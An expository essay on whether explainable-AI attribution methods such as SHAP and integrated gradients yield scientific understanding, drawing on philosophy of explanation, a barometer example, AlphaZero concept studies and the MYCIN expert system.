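# What a Model Used and Why: Whether Explaining Learned Relationships Gives Scientific Understanding

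## What, how and why: the questions asked about a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. Machine-learning models now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, in some cases better than methods built on human theory, so a model may have learned a relationship in nature that nobody has noticed. The techniques of XAI, called interpretability methods, can help scientists find out what that relationship is. People disagree about whether finding it gives anyone scientific understanding, in good part because they use the word "why" for several questions at once.

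A model here is a function from inputs to outputs whose settings a computer has fitted to data. The programmer chooses the general form of the function and a measure of error, and a training procedure then adjusts the settings until the error on known examples is small. A neural network, which is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, may have billions of settings. A programmer can print out every one of them and still not know what in the input mattered. This is a problem for science. Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) complain in *Learning from learning machines* that many AI methods from industry predict what will happen but offer little insight into how or why. Patterns in the data also may not hold in the world.

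In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, the engineer Mengaldo (2024) bases a proposal for scientific discovery on two questions: what "did the machine use to reach a certain decision", and why did it "use the 'what'"? Researchers answer the first with interpretability methods, which identify the relationship between inputs and outputs or, when that isn't possible, the data the model relied on. They have to answer the second through their own reasoning. Mengaldo hopes that the two answers together may uncover the "principles" a machine has learned. He uses the word colloquially for patterns and relationships that may hold on new data.

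He sets aside the further question of how the model used its data. He considers it equally important but often unanswerable, because answering it would require full access to the system's inner workings and to all the relationships among its parts.

The how question is easy to confuse with the what question. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses a case that shows the difference. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time from left to right. A network could work out the contents of each bracket before combining them with what came earlier, or it could keep a running total and flip the plus and minus signs as the brackets require. Both methods give −1, but on reaching the 3, a network using the first should hold the value −1 and one using the second should hold 6. The researchers trained a secondary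 network to extract the intermediate values from the main network's internal activity, and these values fitted the running total better. A list of important inputs could not have shown which method the network used, because every symbol matters under both. Researchers have since worked out the complete method of some small networks, but the how question is still mostly open for large ones.

### Attribution, and a barometer

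The commonest answer to the what question is an attribution: a score for each feature (each measurable property of the input) that measures how much the feature contributed to one particular output. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the formula is short:

attribution = weight × (value − average value)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give it for features that vary independently of one another.

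A storm warning of this kind might use air pressure, read from a barometer and averaging 1013 hectopascals, and humidity, averaging 60 per cent. On an average day the storm score is 0.1. It rises by 0.02 for each hectopascal the barometer reads below 1013 and by 0.005 for each percentage point of humidity above 60. One morning the barometer reads 993 and the humidity is 80 per cent. The pressure reading gets an attribution of −0.02 × (993 − 1013) = 0.4, and the humidity gets 0.005 × (80 − 60) = 0.1. The two add up to 0.5, the difference between that morning's score of 0.6 and the average score of 0.1.

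Now somebody turns the barometer's needle by hand to 1013. The score drops by 0.4, as the attribution predicted, but the storm is as likely as it was before. The attribution correctly described the effect of changing the model's input, but it gave no information about whether moving the needle would change the weather.

Suppose a steel barometer hangs beside the brass one and the two always agree. One model uses the pressure reading from the brass barometer, and a rival uses the reading from the steel one, with the same weight. Their scores are identical every day, so no amount of weather data can be used to distinguish them. Yet the brass barometer has an attribution of 0.4 in the first model and zero in the second. The answer to the what question is therefore a fact about a model, and two models that predict the same storms equally well can have different answers.

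### What SHAP, integrated gradients and relevance maps compute

The short formula is not enough for most models, because they are not linear. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output when no feature is known. It then reveals the features of the case one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output, until it reaches the actual output. The size of a step can depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised this averaging rule in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

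A model needs a value for every input, even "when no feature is known", so the user must decide what to put in place of each hidden feature. In *interventional* SHAP, the fill-in values don't depend on the known features. In *observational* SHAP, they are the values that usually accompany the known features, so if the brass barometer reads 993, the hidden steel one must read 993 too. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines how this choice affects explanations. The table shows what each version gives for the low pressure that morning, if humidity varies independently of pressure.

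| Where the model gets its pressure | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Brass barometer only | brass 0.4, steel 0 | brass 0.2, steel 0.2 |
| Steel barometer only | brass 0, steel 0.4 | brass 0.2, steel 0.2 |
| Half the weight on each | brass 0.2, steel 0.2 | brass 0.2, steel 0.2 |

The interventional scores differ between models even though the predictions never do. The observational scores stay the same because they depend only on how a model behaves on readings that actually occur together, so they are a poor guide to which instrument the model uses.

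Chen and colleagues found a real case like that of the unused barometer. Using American health-survey data on 25,535 people, they fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP assigned no credit to body mass index, while observational SHAP assigned it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

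They argue that the two versions suit different purposes. To help a refused loan applicant, they say, an explanation should be true to the bank's model. In their test on real loan data, changing the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. For biological discovery, they prefer explanations that are true to the data. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. This doesn't show that observational SHAP identifies causes. All 40 causes were among the candidates, so spreading credit over genes that vary together raised the chance of finding them. If the features were two barometers used to predict a storm, observational SHAP would spread credit over both, though neither causes the storm.

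*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly, and it can mislead on its own. Suppose the storm score levels off once the pressure falls below 1000. At 993, a small change in pressure doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though low pressure is the main reason the score is high. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, moving in a straight line to the actual input and adding up the gradients along the way. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

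For the linear storm model, with the average day as baseline, integrated gradients gives the same 0.4 and 0.1. In other cases, its results can differ from those of Shapley's rule. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature whose value is 1, while Shapley's rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

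A relevance map displays attributions on the input, highlighting the pixels with the highest scores. One way to make it, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts at the network's output and distributes credit backwards through the layers to the pixels. Zednik illustrates its use with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to tell sunny scenes from cloudy ones. A relevance map would probably have highlighted the sky. The map helps only when a person can recognise what the highlighted pixels show, and Zednik points out that models often track features people can't recognise.

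### How far attributions deserve trust

Checking an attribution is harder than computing one. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could reliably tell the two apart. There is also usually no known correct answer to compare it with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest looking for agreement between different methods, provided that each method first gives consistent results across comparable cases. Without that condition, several methods could agree and all be wrong. In practice, methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the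 features in the same order. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, and conclude that every method relies on assumptions.

The sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 can at least expose a bad method. The researcher scrambles a network's weights, or retrains the network on shuffled labels, and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network had learned. A faithful method must pass these checks, but passing does not prove that a method is faithful.

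*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also shows mathematical limits on methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity means that if the features do not interact in the model, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, someone who relies on such attributions to infer how the output responds to a change in a feature can do no better than guess at random. For example, suppose a warning score depends only on pressure and is 0.4 higher at 993 than at the baseline of 1013. Completeness fixes the attribution at 0.4, whether the score is rising, level or falling as the pressure passes 993. The result does not apply to linear models. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend brute force, which here means varying the pressure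 across its whole range and recording the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, which matters because the theorem is about worst cases and a defender of SHAP could reply that real models are better behaved. More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turned the case of the two barometers into a theorem. When features move together so closely that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and decisive about every pair of features. Averaging over the good models restores consistency but leaves such features tied, which seems the right result for the brass and steel barometers.

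The most troubling recent evidence comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark as a clue. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, once the watermark stopped going with dogs. The relevance maps should have shown the difference between these networks and the others, but all five methods highlighted the watermark for every network, including those trained without it. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue accounted for at most 3% of the variation in its relative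 importance on the maps.

Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when watermarks appeared in the test images, so a watermark may really have affected their outputs, which gives the maps some support. Even so, a bright patch does not justify the usual inference that the model has learned a relationship. The result concerns image networks and does not affect the arithmetic of the storm score.

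Even a correct attribution can point to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the barometer is badly made and its reading drifts with the temperature of the room. A good model would then also use a room thermometer to correct the drift, and the thermometer would receive an attribution even though room temperature is unrelated to storms. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues from cases like this that measuring a feature's importance requires causal knowledge, which the model's user must supply.

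People still use feature attribution despite these problems. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, and 59% wanted an explanation to help them understand patterns in their data. About three quarters of this small sample called the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% did not know how to check the quality of the explanations they got. The available tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

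### Three questions in the word "why"

Suppose all these difficulties are resolved and a forecaster has a faithful attribution of 0.4 for the brass barometer. If somebody asks why, they could mean at least three things.

They may want to know why training produced a model that relies on that barometer. This is the why question about the model, and the answer lies in the data, the objective and the architecture. Low readings came before storms in the records, so giving weight to pressure reduced the error. The fitting method may explain why the model relies on the brass barometer and not the steel one. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights, tends to pick a few features from a group that vary together, while a related method, the elastic net, spreads the weight among them. Two teams with the same records could therefore get different answers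 to the what question only because they used different fitting methods.

Or they may want to know why low readings go with storms, which is the why question about the world. Air flows towards a region of low pressure and rises, expanding and cooling until its water vapour condenses into cloud and rain. The barometer measures the pressure but doesn't affect the weather. Nobody could get this explanation by studying the model's weights, and it would be true even if nobody had built the model.

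Finally, they may want a reason to accept the warning. Here the model's record on days outside the training data matters most, along with the condition of the instrument and whether circumstances are still the same. If the barometer is carried about 170 metres up a hill, it will read some 20 hectopascals lower in the same weather, and the model will add 0.4 to the score on every fine day. The warning will then be worthless, even though the attribution is still faithful. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even a good record and a clear explanation may not be enough, because trust is a decision to act on an output and depends on a person's goals and tolerance of risk. A fishing crew and a commuter with an umbrella could reasonably treat the same score differently.

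Mengaldo's why question is worded as a question about the model, but he wants scientists to answer it with a claim about the world. He connects the two by openly assuming that the model is "causal" and has learned something real about the phenomenon. He also warns that a model's patterns may be spurious and lead scientists to pursue the wrong answers. The barometer suggests that even a pattern that isn't spurious may not reveal a cause. The link between low readings and storms holds year after year, and a model can rely on it with good results, but the barometer doesn't cause the storms.

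Zednik sorts the questions by who needs the answer, using a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr devised for explaining minds and brains. His running example is a bank's system for assessing loan risk. The teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know *what* the system does, meaning which inputs it takes and which number it returns. The engineers who maintain it need to know *how* it works and sometimes *where*, in which piece of hardware, a step takes place. The employee who decides on the loan, the examiner who checks for discrimination and the applicant need to know *why* the system does what it does. For Zednik, answering a why-question means identifying the regularity in the environment that the system's behaviour tracks, which requires looking at the world in which the system learned rather than inside the machine.

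Applied to the barometer, the answer to Zednik's why question is that low readings have tended to come before storms. This answers much of the why question about the model but not the one about the world, because a meteorologist would want that regularity explained. A bank hardly needs such an explanation, since a lender can act on a dependable correlation without a theory of debt. Zednik's list of the people involved with a system, taken from Tomsett and colleagues, has six categories, ranging from the system's creators to the people whose data was used to train it. It does not include scientists who hope to learn about nature from the model.

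## When a learned relationship counts as a scientific principle

Scientists who hope to learn about nature from a model are looking for what Mengaldo calls "principles". He usually puts the word in quotation marks when he means what a machine has learned and leaves them off when he means something like Newton's law of gravitation, but he describes the two in much the same way. Both are supposed to hold for observations that weren't used to derive them. A diagram in his paper has one column that runs from a scientist's observations through hypothetical rules to empirical validation, and another that runs from a machine's data through training to testing. Both columns end in the word "principles".

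People normally expect more than this from a scientific theory. They use it to explain why things happen and to work out what would happen in circumstances that have never arisen.

The mathematician Strogatz (2018), in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, seems to have had this fuller sense in mind when he wrote about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Strogatz wrote that AlphaZero gave "every appearance of having discovered some important principles about chess" but couldn't share them with anyone, at least not yet. He inferred from the program's results and style of play that there were principles, but did not state any of them.

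### What a test on held-out data can show

Mengaldo posted a version of his paper for open review in July 2025, and one referee objected to treating the two kinds of generality alike. *Review of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science”* points out that held-out test data is still very similar to the training data. On a different dataset, the "principles" may no longer be valid, or the model will at least need some retraining. The referee therefore places the model's generality "at a lower level" than that of mathematical and physical principles.

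The statistics support the objection. Researchers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside as a test set, so both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of such cases wrong. On *n* test cases drawn independently from that mix, the share it gets wrong will usually lie within two standard errors of *p*, where

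standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 10,000 test cases and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The test estimates the error rate precisely, but only for the mix of cases it contains.

Now suppose that one case in 10,000 comes from high ground, and that the storm model is wrong about all of these. A test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and on average these cases add 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. Then the model is used in a mountain region where 30% of cases come from high ground. If it is still wrong about 5% of the others, its error rate there is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 5% = 33.5%. A larger test set from the original mix would still give an overall error rate of about 5%. If the original records contain no high ground at all, no test set taken from them can reveal the problem.

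Consecutive days in weather records resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of the training days into the test set and makes the score too high. Holding out a whole region, hospital or decade gives a harder test. A model that passes works under one kind of change but may still fail under another.

The referee overstates the contrast by saying that physical principles apply to all possible datasets. Many accepted laws have limits. Hooke's law says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but it fails if the spring is stretched too far. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, but the law has known exceptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes. Generality is therefore a matter of degree. Still, engineers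 who use Hooke's law know roughly where it stops holding, and they couldn't learn that about a model from a good score on held-out data.

### Laws and accidents

A generalisation may hold for every case it covers and still not be a law. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, imagine a basket that contains only red apples. "Every apple in the basket is red" is true and general in form, but nobody would use it to explain why one of the apples is red. If somebody learned the rule from a random half of the apples and tested it on the other half, it would get a perfect score. Random splitting makes the halves alike whatever the reason for the colour, so we cannot tell from the score whether the rule is a law or an accident.

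The philosopher Nelson Goodman had given a similar example in 1947. All the coins in his pocket on VE Day were silver, but it doesn't follow that a penny would have been silver if he had put it there. "All butter melts at 150 degrees Fahrenheit" is different, because it supports the claim that a piece of butter nobody heated would have melted if it had been heated to that temperature. Goodman called generalisations like the one about butter lawlike. He later connected the idea with evidence. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the next man to be one.

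According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel accepted that supporting claims about what would have happened is a sign of a law, but he found such claims too problematic to use in defining one. He and Oppenheim instead tried barring fundamental laws from mentioning particular objects, such as the basket. They saw that an invented word could get around this ban. Suppose a thing is "ferple" if it is either an apple in the basket or a sample of ferric oxide, the red compound in rust. "Everything ferple is red" is then true, names no particular object and has unlimited scope, but it isn't a law. They had no precise rule for excluding such words.

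This old puzzle arises in practice with neural networks. Training creates internal features that help reduce error, whether or not each corresponds to a single kind of thing, and researchers often find units that respond to several unrelated things. A true generalisation about such a unit could be much like the one about ferple objects.

Success on new cases is better evidence of a law than a random split, but it isn't conclusive. In the 1770s the astronomer Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the sun, with the Earth's distance as the unit:

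distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 2 for Mars, and the value for Mercury is just 0.4. The formula fitted all the planets then known, but left a gap at 2.8, where no planet was known. William Herschel then discovered Uranus at 19.2, where the formula gives 19.6, and Giuseppe Piazzi found the asteroid Ceres in the gap. But the formula gives 38.8 for Neptune, which turned out to be at 30.1. Hempel and Oppenheim use the case to argue that a law must be true, not merely well supported. On their view, the discovery of Neptune showed that Bode's formula had never been a law. Kepler's laws also concern only a few planets, but they qualify as laws because they follow from more comprehensive ones.

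In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright instead distinguished phenomenological laws from fundamental laws. Phenomenological laws describe what happens in a particular kind of system, such as a certain type of amplifier. Fundamental laws are the abstract equations that physicists use to explain them. Cartwright argued that the phenomenological laws are truer. The law of gravitation by itself gives the wrong force between two bodies that also carry electric charge, and physicists add corrections and approximations to apply such equations to real systems. On this view, a learned relationship that accurately describes one kind of system would resemble a phenomenological law, the kind she considered truer.

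### Four accounts of explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explaining something means deducing it from laws and the circumstances. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube expands first and gives the mercury more room, so the level drops until the heat reaches the mercury. The premises must be true and testable, and the deduction must require at least one law. An adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had worked it out before the event.

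The standard difficulty is that a fact can be deduced from laws without being explained by the deduction. If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the laws of light imply a shadow 10 metres long, which explains the shadow's length. But anyone can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. Wesley Salmon added a case with an irrelevant premise. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that John Jones, a man who takes them, won't become pregnant, although the pills have nothing to do with it.

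The flagpole problem can easily arise with a model. A model that estimates the heights of poles from photographs may do well by measuring their shadows, and a faithful attribution will then highlight the shadow.

James Woodward's remedy, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is to look for relationships that survive intervention. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole. The relationship doesn't have to hold everywhere. Hooke's law can explain a spring's behaviour because, within limits, it still holds when someone changes the stretch.

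Observation alone often can't replace the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different causal structures can produce the same statistical relationships. Suppose that air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm. Readings and storms will then be correlated, but once the pressure is known, the reading will add no information about storms. Both facts would also hold if the reading affected the pressure and the pressure affected the storm. Turning the needle by hand would distinguish the two cases, because it would affect storms only in the second.

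Woodward's account has trouble with mathematical explanations. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because three doesn't divide 23, and no intervention could make three divide 23.

Philip Kitcher, following Michael Friedman, proposed that explanation is unification, which means deriving many different facts from the same few patterns of argument. Biologists, for instance, explain both the beaks of finches and drug resistance in bacteria by saying that individuals varied, some variants left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the difference. Kitcher could handle both of the awkward cases above. One argument already covers every man, whether or not he takes the pills, so mentioning them gains nothing. People already explain an object's height by how it was made, which also works for poles in the dark, so a separate pattern that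 starts from shadows would be redundant.

Eric Barnes replied in 1992 that some backward deductions unify just as much as forward ones. An astronomer can calculate last year's positions of the planets from today's as easily as today's from last year's, but today's positions don't explain last year's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise another problem. If one generalisation holds for systems made of very different things, people want to know why, but a simple unification account gives them no reason to ask.

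Henk de Regt focuses more on the people who explain. He argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation based on a theory they can use. A good sign that they can use a theory is that they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. In his favourite example, anyone who thinks of the gas in a sealed container as moving molecules can see that heating makes them hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. The difficulty is that this ability depends on training and period, and people can also have it with a false theory, as chemists did when they reasoned fluently about phlogiston, which does not exist.

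No account of what makes a relationship a scientific principle is generally accepted. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, treat the main accounts as complementary and draw from them the single aim of finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that explains the largest collection of observations. A mechanism consists of entities and the activities through which they change. On this view, a scientific law is a mechanism of exceptionally broad scope, and biology can have mechanisms even where it has no general laws.

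### Four tests for a learned relationship

These accounts suggest four questions to put to any relationship that somebody has extracted from a model:

1. Does it hold outside the data it came from?
2. Can people use it to predict what an intervention would do?
3. Can people state it and use it without the model?
4. Does it follow from other knowledge, or unify it?

Each of these is a matter of degree in practice, and a relationship can do well on some and badly on others. The table applies them to three relationships unrelated to neural networks.

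| Relationship | Holds outside its data | Predicts interventions | Usable without a model | Connected with other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low barometer readings go with storms | In other years, but not if somebody carries the barometer uphill | No | Yes | Yes, through the physics of air |
| Bode's formula | For Uranus and Ceres, not for Neptune | No | Yes | No accepted derivation |
| Hooke's law | For most springs, up to a limit | Yes, up to that limit | Yes | Yes, through the forces between atoms |

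The requirement that a relationship **hold outside its data** comes from Hempel and Oppenheim, who required laws to be universal, and from Goodman, who required them to extend to cases nobody has examined. Almost everyone accepts some version of it. But Woodward would object to making wide scope a condition of explanation, because a relationship that holds in a single factory can explain what happens there if it still holds when the engineers make changes.

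**Predicting interventions** is Woodward's criterion. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have made it a separate requirement, because they thought that causes amount to regularities. The criterion also doesn't apply to relationships between mathematical objects. In biology, researchers can often test predictions about interventions directly by switching off a gene. Several groups have trained large models on the gene activity of single cells, hoping the models would learn which genes control which. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which these models did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of such interventions. Another study found that the models' internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which regulate which. Genes can be active together without one regulating the other, just as a barometer can fall before a storm without causing it.

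The case for requiring that people can **state and use the relationship without the model** rests on de Regt. Hempel and Oppenheim would reject this requirement, because their conditions for explanation concern logic and truth, and a deduction too long for anyone to follow could meet them. Many mathematicians have felt that such deductions lack something. Strogatz recalls the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, which two mathematicians proved with a computer in the 1970s. Their colleagues already believed the theorem and wanted to know why it was true, which the proof didn't help them understand.

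Researchers have since tested this point in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts corresponded to patterns in the program's internal activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that human players lack. They searched the network's internal activity for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that a weaker version of the program could not learn from examples, then about a quarter of the rest, which did not fit AlphaZero's own games better than human ones.

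Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The evidence is thin because there was no control group, a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and studying the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. If the effect is real, the grandmasters learned to use something that nobody can yet put into words with any confidence, since the method produces no written description. De Regt might count that as a beginning of understanding, because he cares about skill. But it would be hard for other scientists to build on, because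 they need to be able to check a claim and calculate with it. Mengaldo sees a possible way forward in symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a formula to fit the data, but he says the gap between an expert's explanation and a mathematical model is still large.

Kitcher supports the demand that a relationship **follow from other knowledge or unify it**. So do Hempel and Oppenheim, who hold that a law of limited scope counts as a law because it follows from a wider one. Such a derivation is useful because it shows where the narrower law will fail. Galileo's law, that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate, follows from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the Earth. The same derivation gives a rate about 11% lower at a height of 400 kilometres, which measurements made at ground level would not have revealed.

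Cartwright would resist the demand for a derivation, because she thinks derivations from fundamental laws succeed only with a good deal of adjustment. There is also a historical reason for caution. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which he had fitted to four measurements. It had no more basis in theory than Bode's formula, but further lines in the spectrum agreed with it, and in 1913 Niels Bohr derived it from his model of the atom. Anyone who insisted on a derivation in 1885 would have rejected a real law along with Bode's false one. A learned relationship that connects with nothing else may therefore deserve more testing, as Balmer's formula did, but its isolation is a poor reason to discard it.

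### Prediction without principles

An instrumentalist would say that most of this is irrelevant, because a theory is a tool for prediction and need only be reliable. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, write that the physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged physical theories by how well they describe phenomena, not by their power to explain. Early positivists distrusted the idea of explanation because philosophers had used it to introduce factors that science could not investigate.

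Instrumentalists have a good practical case. A sailor who heeds a falling barometer is safer, with or without a theory of storms. People can also check a forecast against the weather, while their sense of having understood something is unreliable. Chemists once thought they understood combustion as the release of phlogiston, and they were wrong.

There may also be no compact law to find. Physicists may have had their early successes with gravity and light because those phenomena follow short equations, and living cells may not. Counting shows that the absence of a compact law is at least possible. Suppose a yes-or-no outcome depends on 20 yes-or-no features. There are 1,048,576 combinations of features, so a complete table of outcomes takes that many bits. The number of possible tables is 2 to the power 1,048,576, but there are fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000 descriptions shorter than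 a million bits. So almost none of the tables has a description even 5% shorter than the table itself.

When a model predicts well on new cases, there must be some regularity behind its success, because no model could learn from a sample to predict outcomes that were random. But that regularity could take millions of numbers to write down, in which case the model might be the shortest useful statement of it that anyone will ever have.

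Strogatz imagines a future machine that finds patterns in the immune system or in cancer that no human can follow. People treat it as an oracle, because they can confirm its predictions by experiment but never see why it is right. He thinks they might eventually stop minding, since the machine would be curing their diseases. De Regt and Dennis Dieks had used the same image in 2005 to argue the opposite. They wrote that if an oracle's statements always came true, nobody would call this a great scientific success, because nobody would understand how the predictions came about.

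Instrumentalists can accept the first two of the four tests, because they want predictions to hold in new conditions and the result of an experiment is one more thing to predict. They object to the other two, which require people to be able to state the relationship and connect it with other knowledge. But these tests are also useful in practice, because a record of good predictions covers only the conditions somebody has already tried. Someone who knows why air pressure falls with height can correct the barometer before carrying it up a hill. With only the model, they would discover the problem through false alarms. An instrumentalist can admit this and still value the explanation only as a means to better forecasts, so it may not be worth finding if the barometer will never leave the harbour.

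## Two medical systems whose rules could be read

Opacity alone does not explain the missing "why". A neural network has too many settings for anyone to read, so it may contain reasons that people can't see. But two medical systems with short, readable rules also lacked the reasons for those rules. One was a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, and the other was a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die.

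### MYCIN and its WHY command

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. Medical experts and programmers wrote its rules by hand, rather than fitting them to data, in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". For example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain dye), MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes a common cause of meningitis.

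The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could give an identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions, either through further rules or by questioning the doctor. The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which the doctor typed WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the rule that used the family to identify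 the organism.

The HOW command traced the reasoning in the opposite direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the point about oxygen, it cited another rule. When asked about the gram stain, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations are hard to improve on as answers to the what and how questions. MYCIN generated them from the same rules it ran, so they were faithful, and doctors could follow the chain down to facts they had typed in themselves. But WHY only showed which rule needed a fact and what that rule would conclude. It didn't explain why anyone should believe the rule.

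### The reason behind the tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in 1975, and a one-line rule soon puzzled him: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He analyzed what was missing in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), an edited version of which appeared as the book chapter *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

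Tetracycline is an antibiotic that settles in a young child's growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule against prescribing it to young children but not this medical explanation. The system could still advise doctors correctly, because the drug blackens teeth by the same process in every child.

The reason for a rule matters in cases its writers did not foresee. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a child but the infection might, so a doctor who knows that the rule is there to protect teeth can decide to break it. He also describes an outbreak of meningitis around San Francisco from *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. These patients caught it without going there, because freak winds had carried the fungus to them. An expert could make sense of this by thinking about how the fungus gets into the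 body, but MYCIN's rules gave it no way to do so.

A readable rule can also mislead a careful reader. One of the meningitis rules applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The people who wrote the rule added the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, so there was no point in asking. A reader could wrongly conclude that age alters what alcohol does to the body. The order of MYCIN's questions could mislead in the same way, since it often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules.

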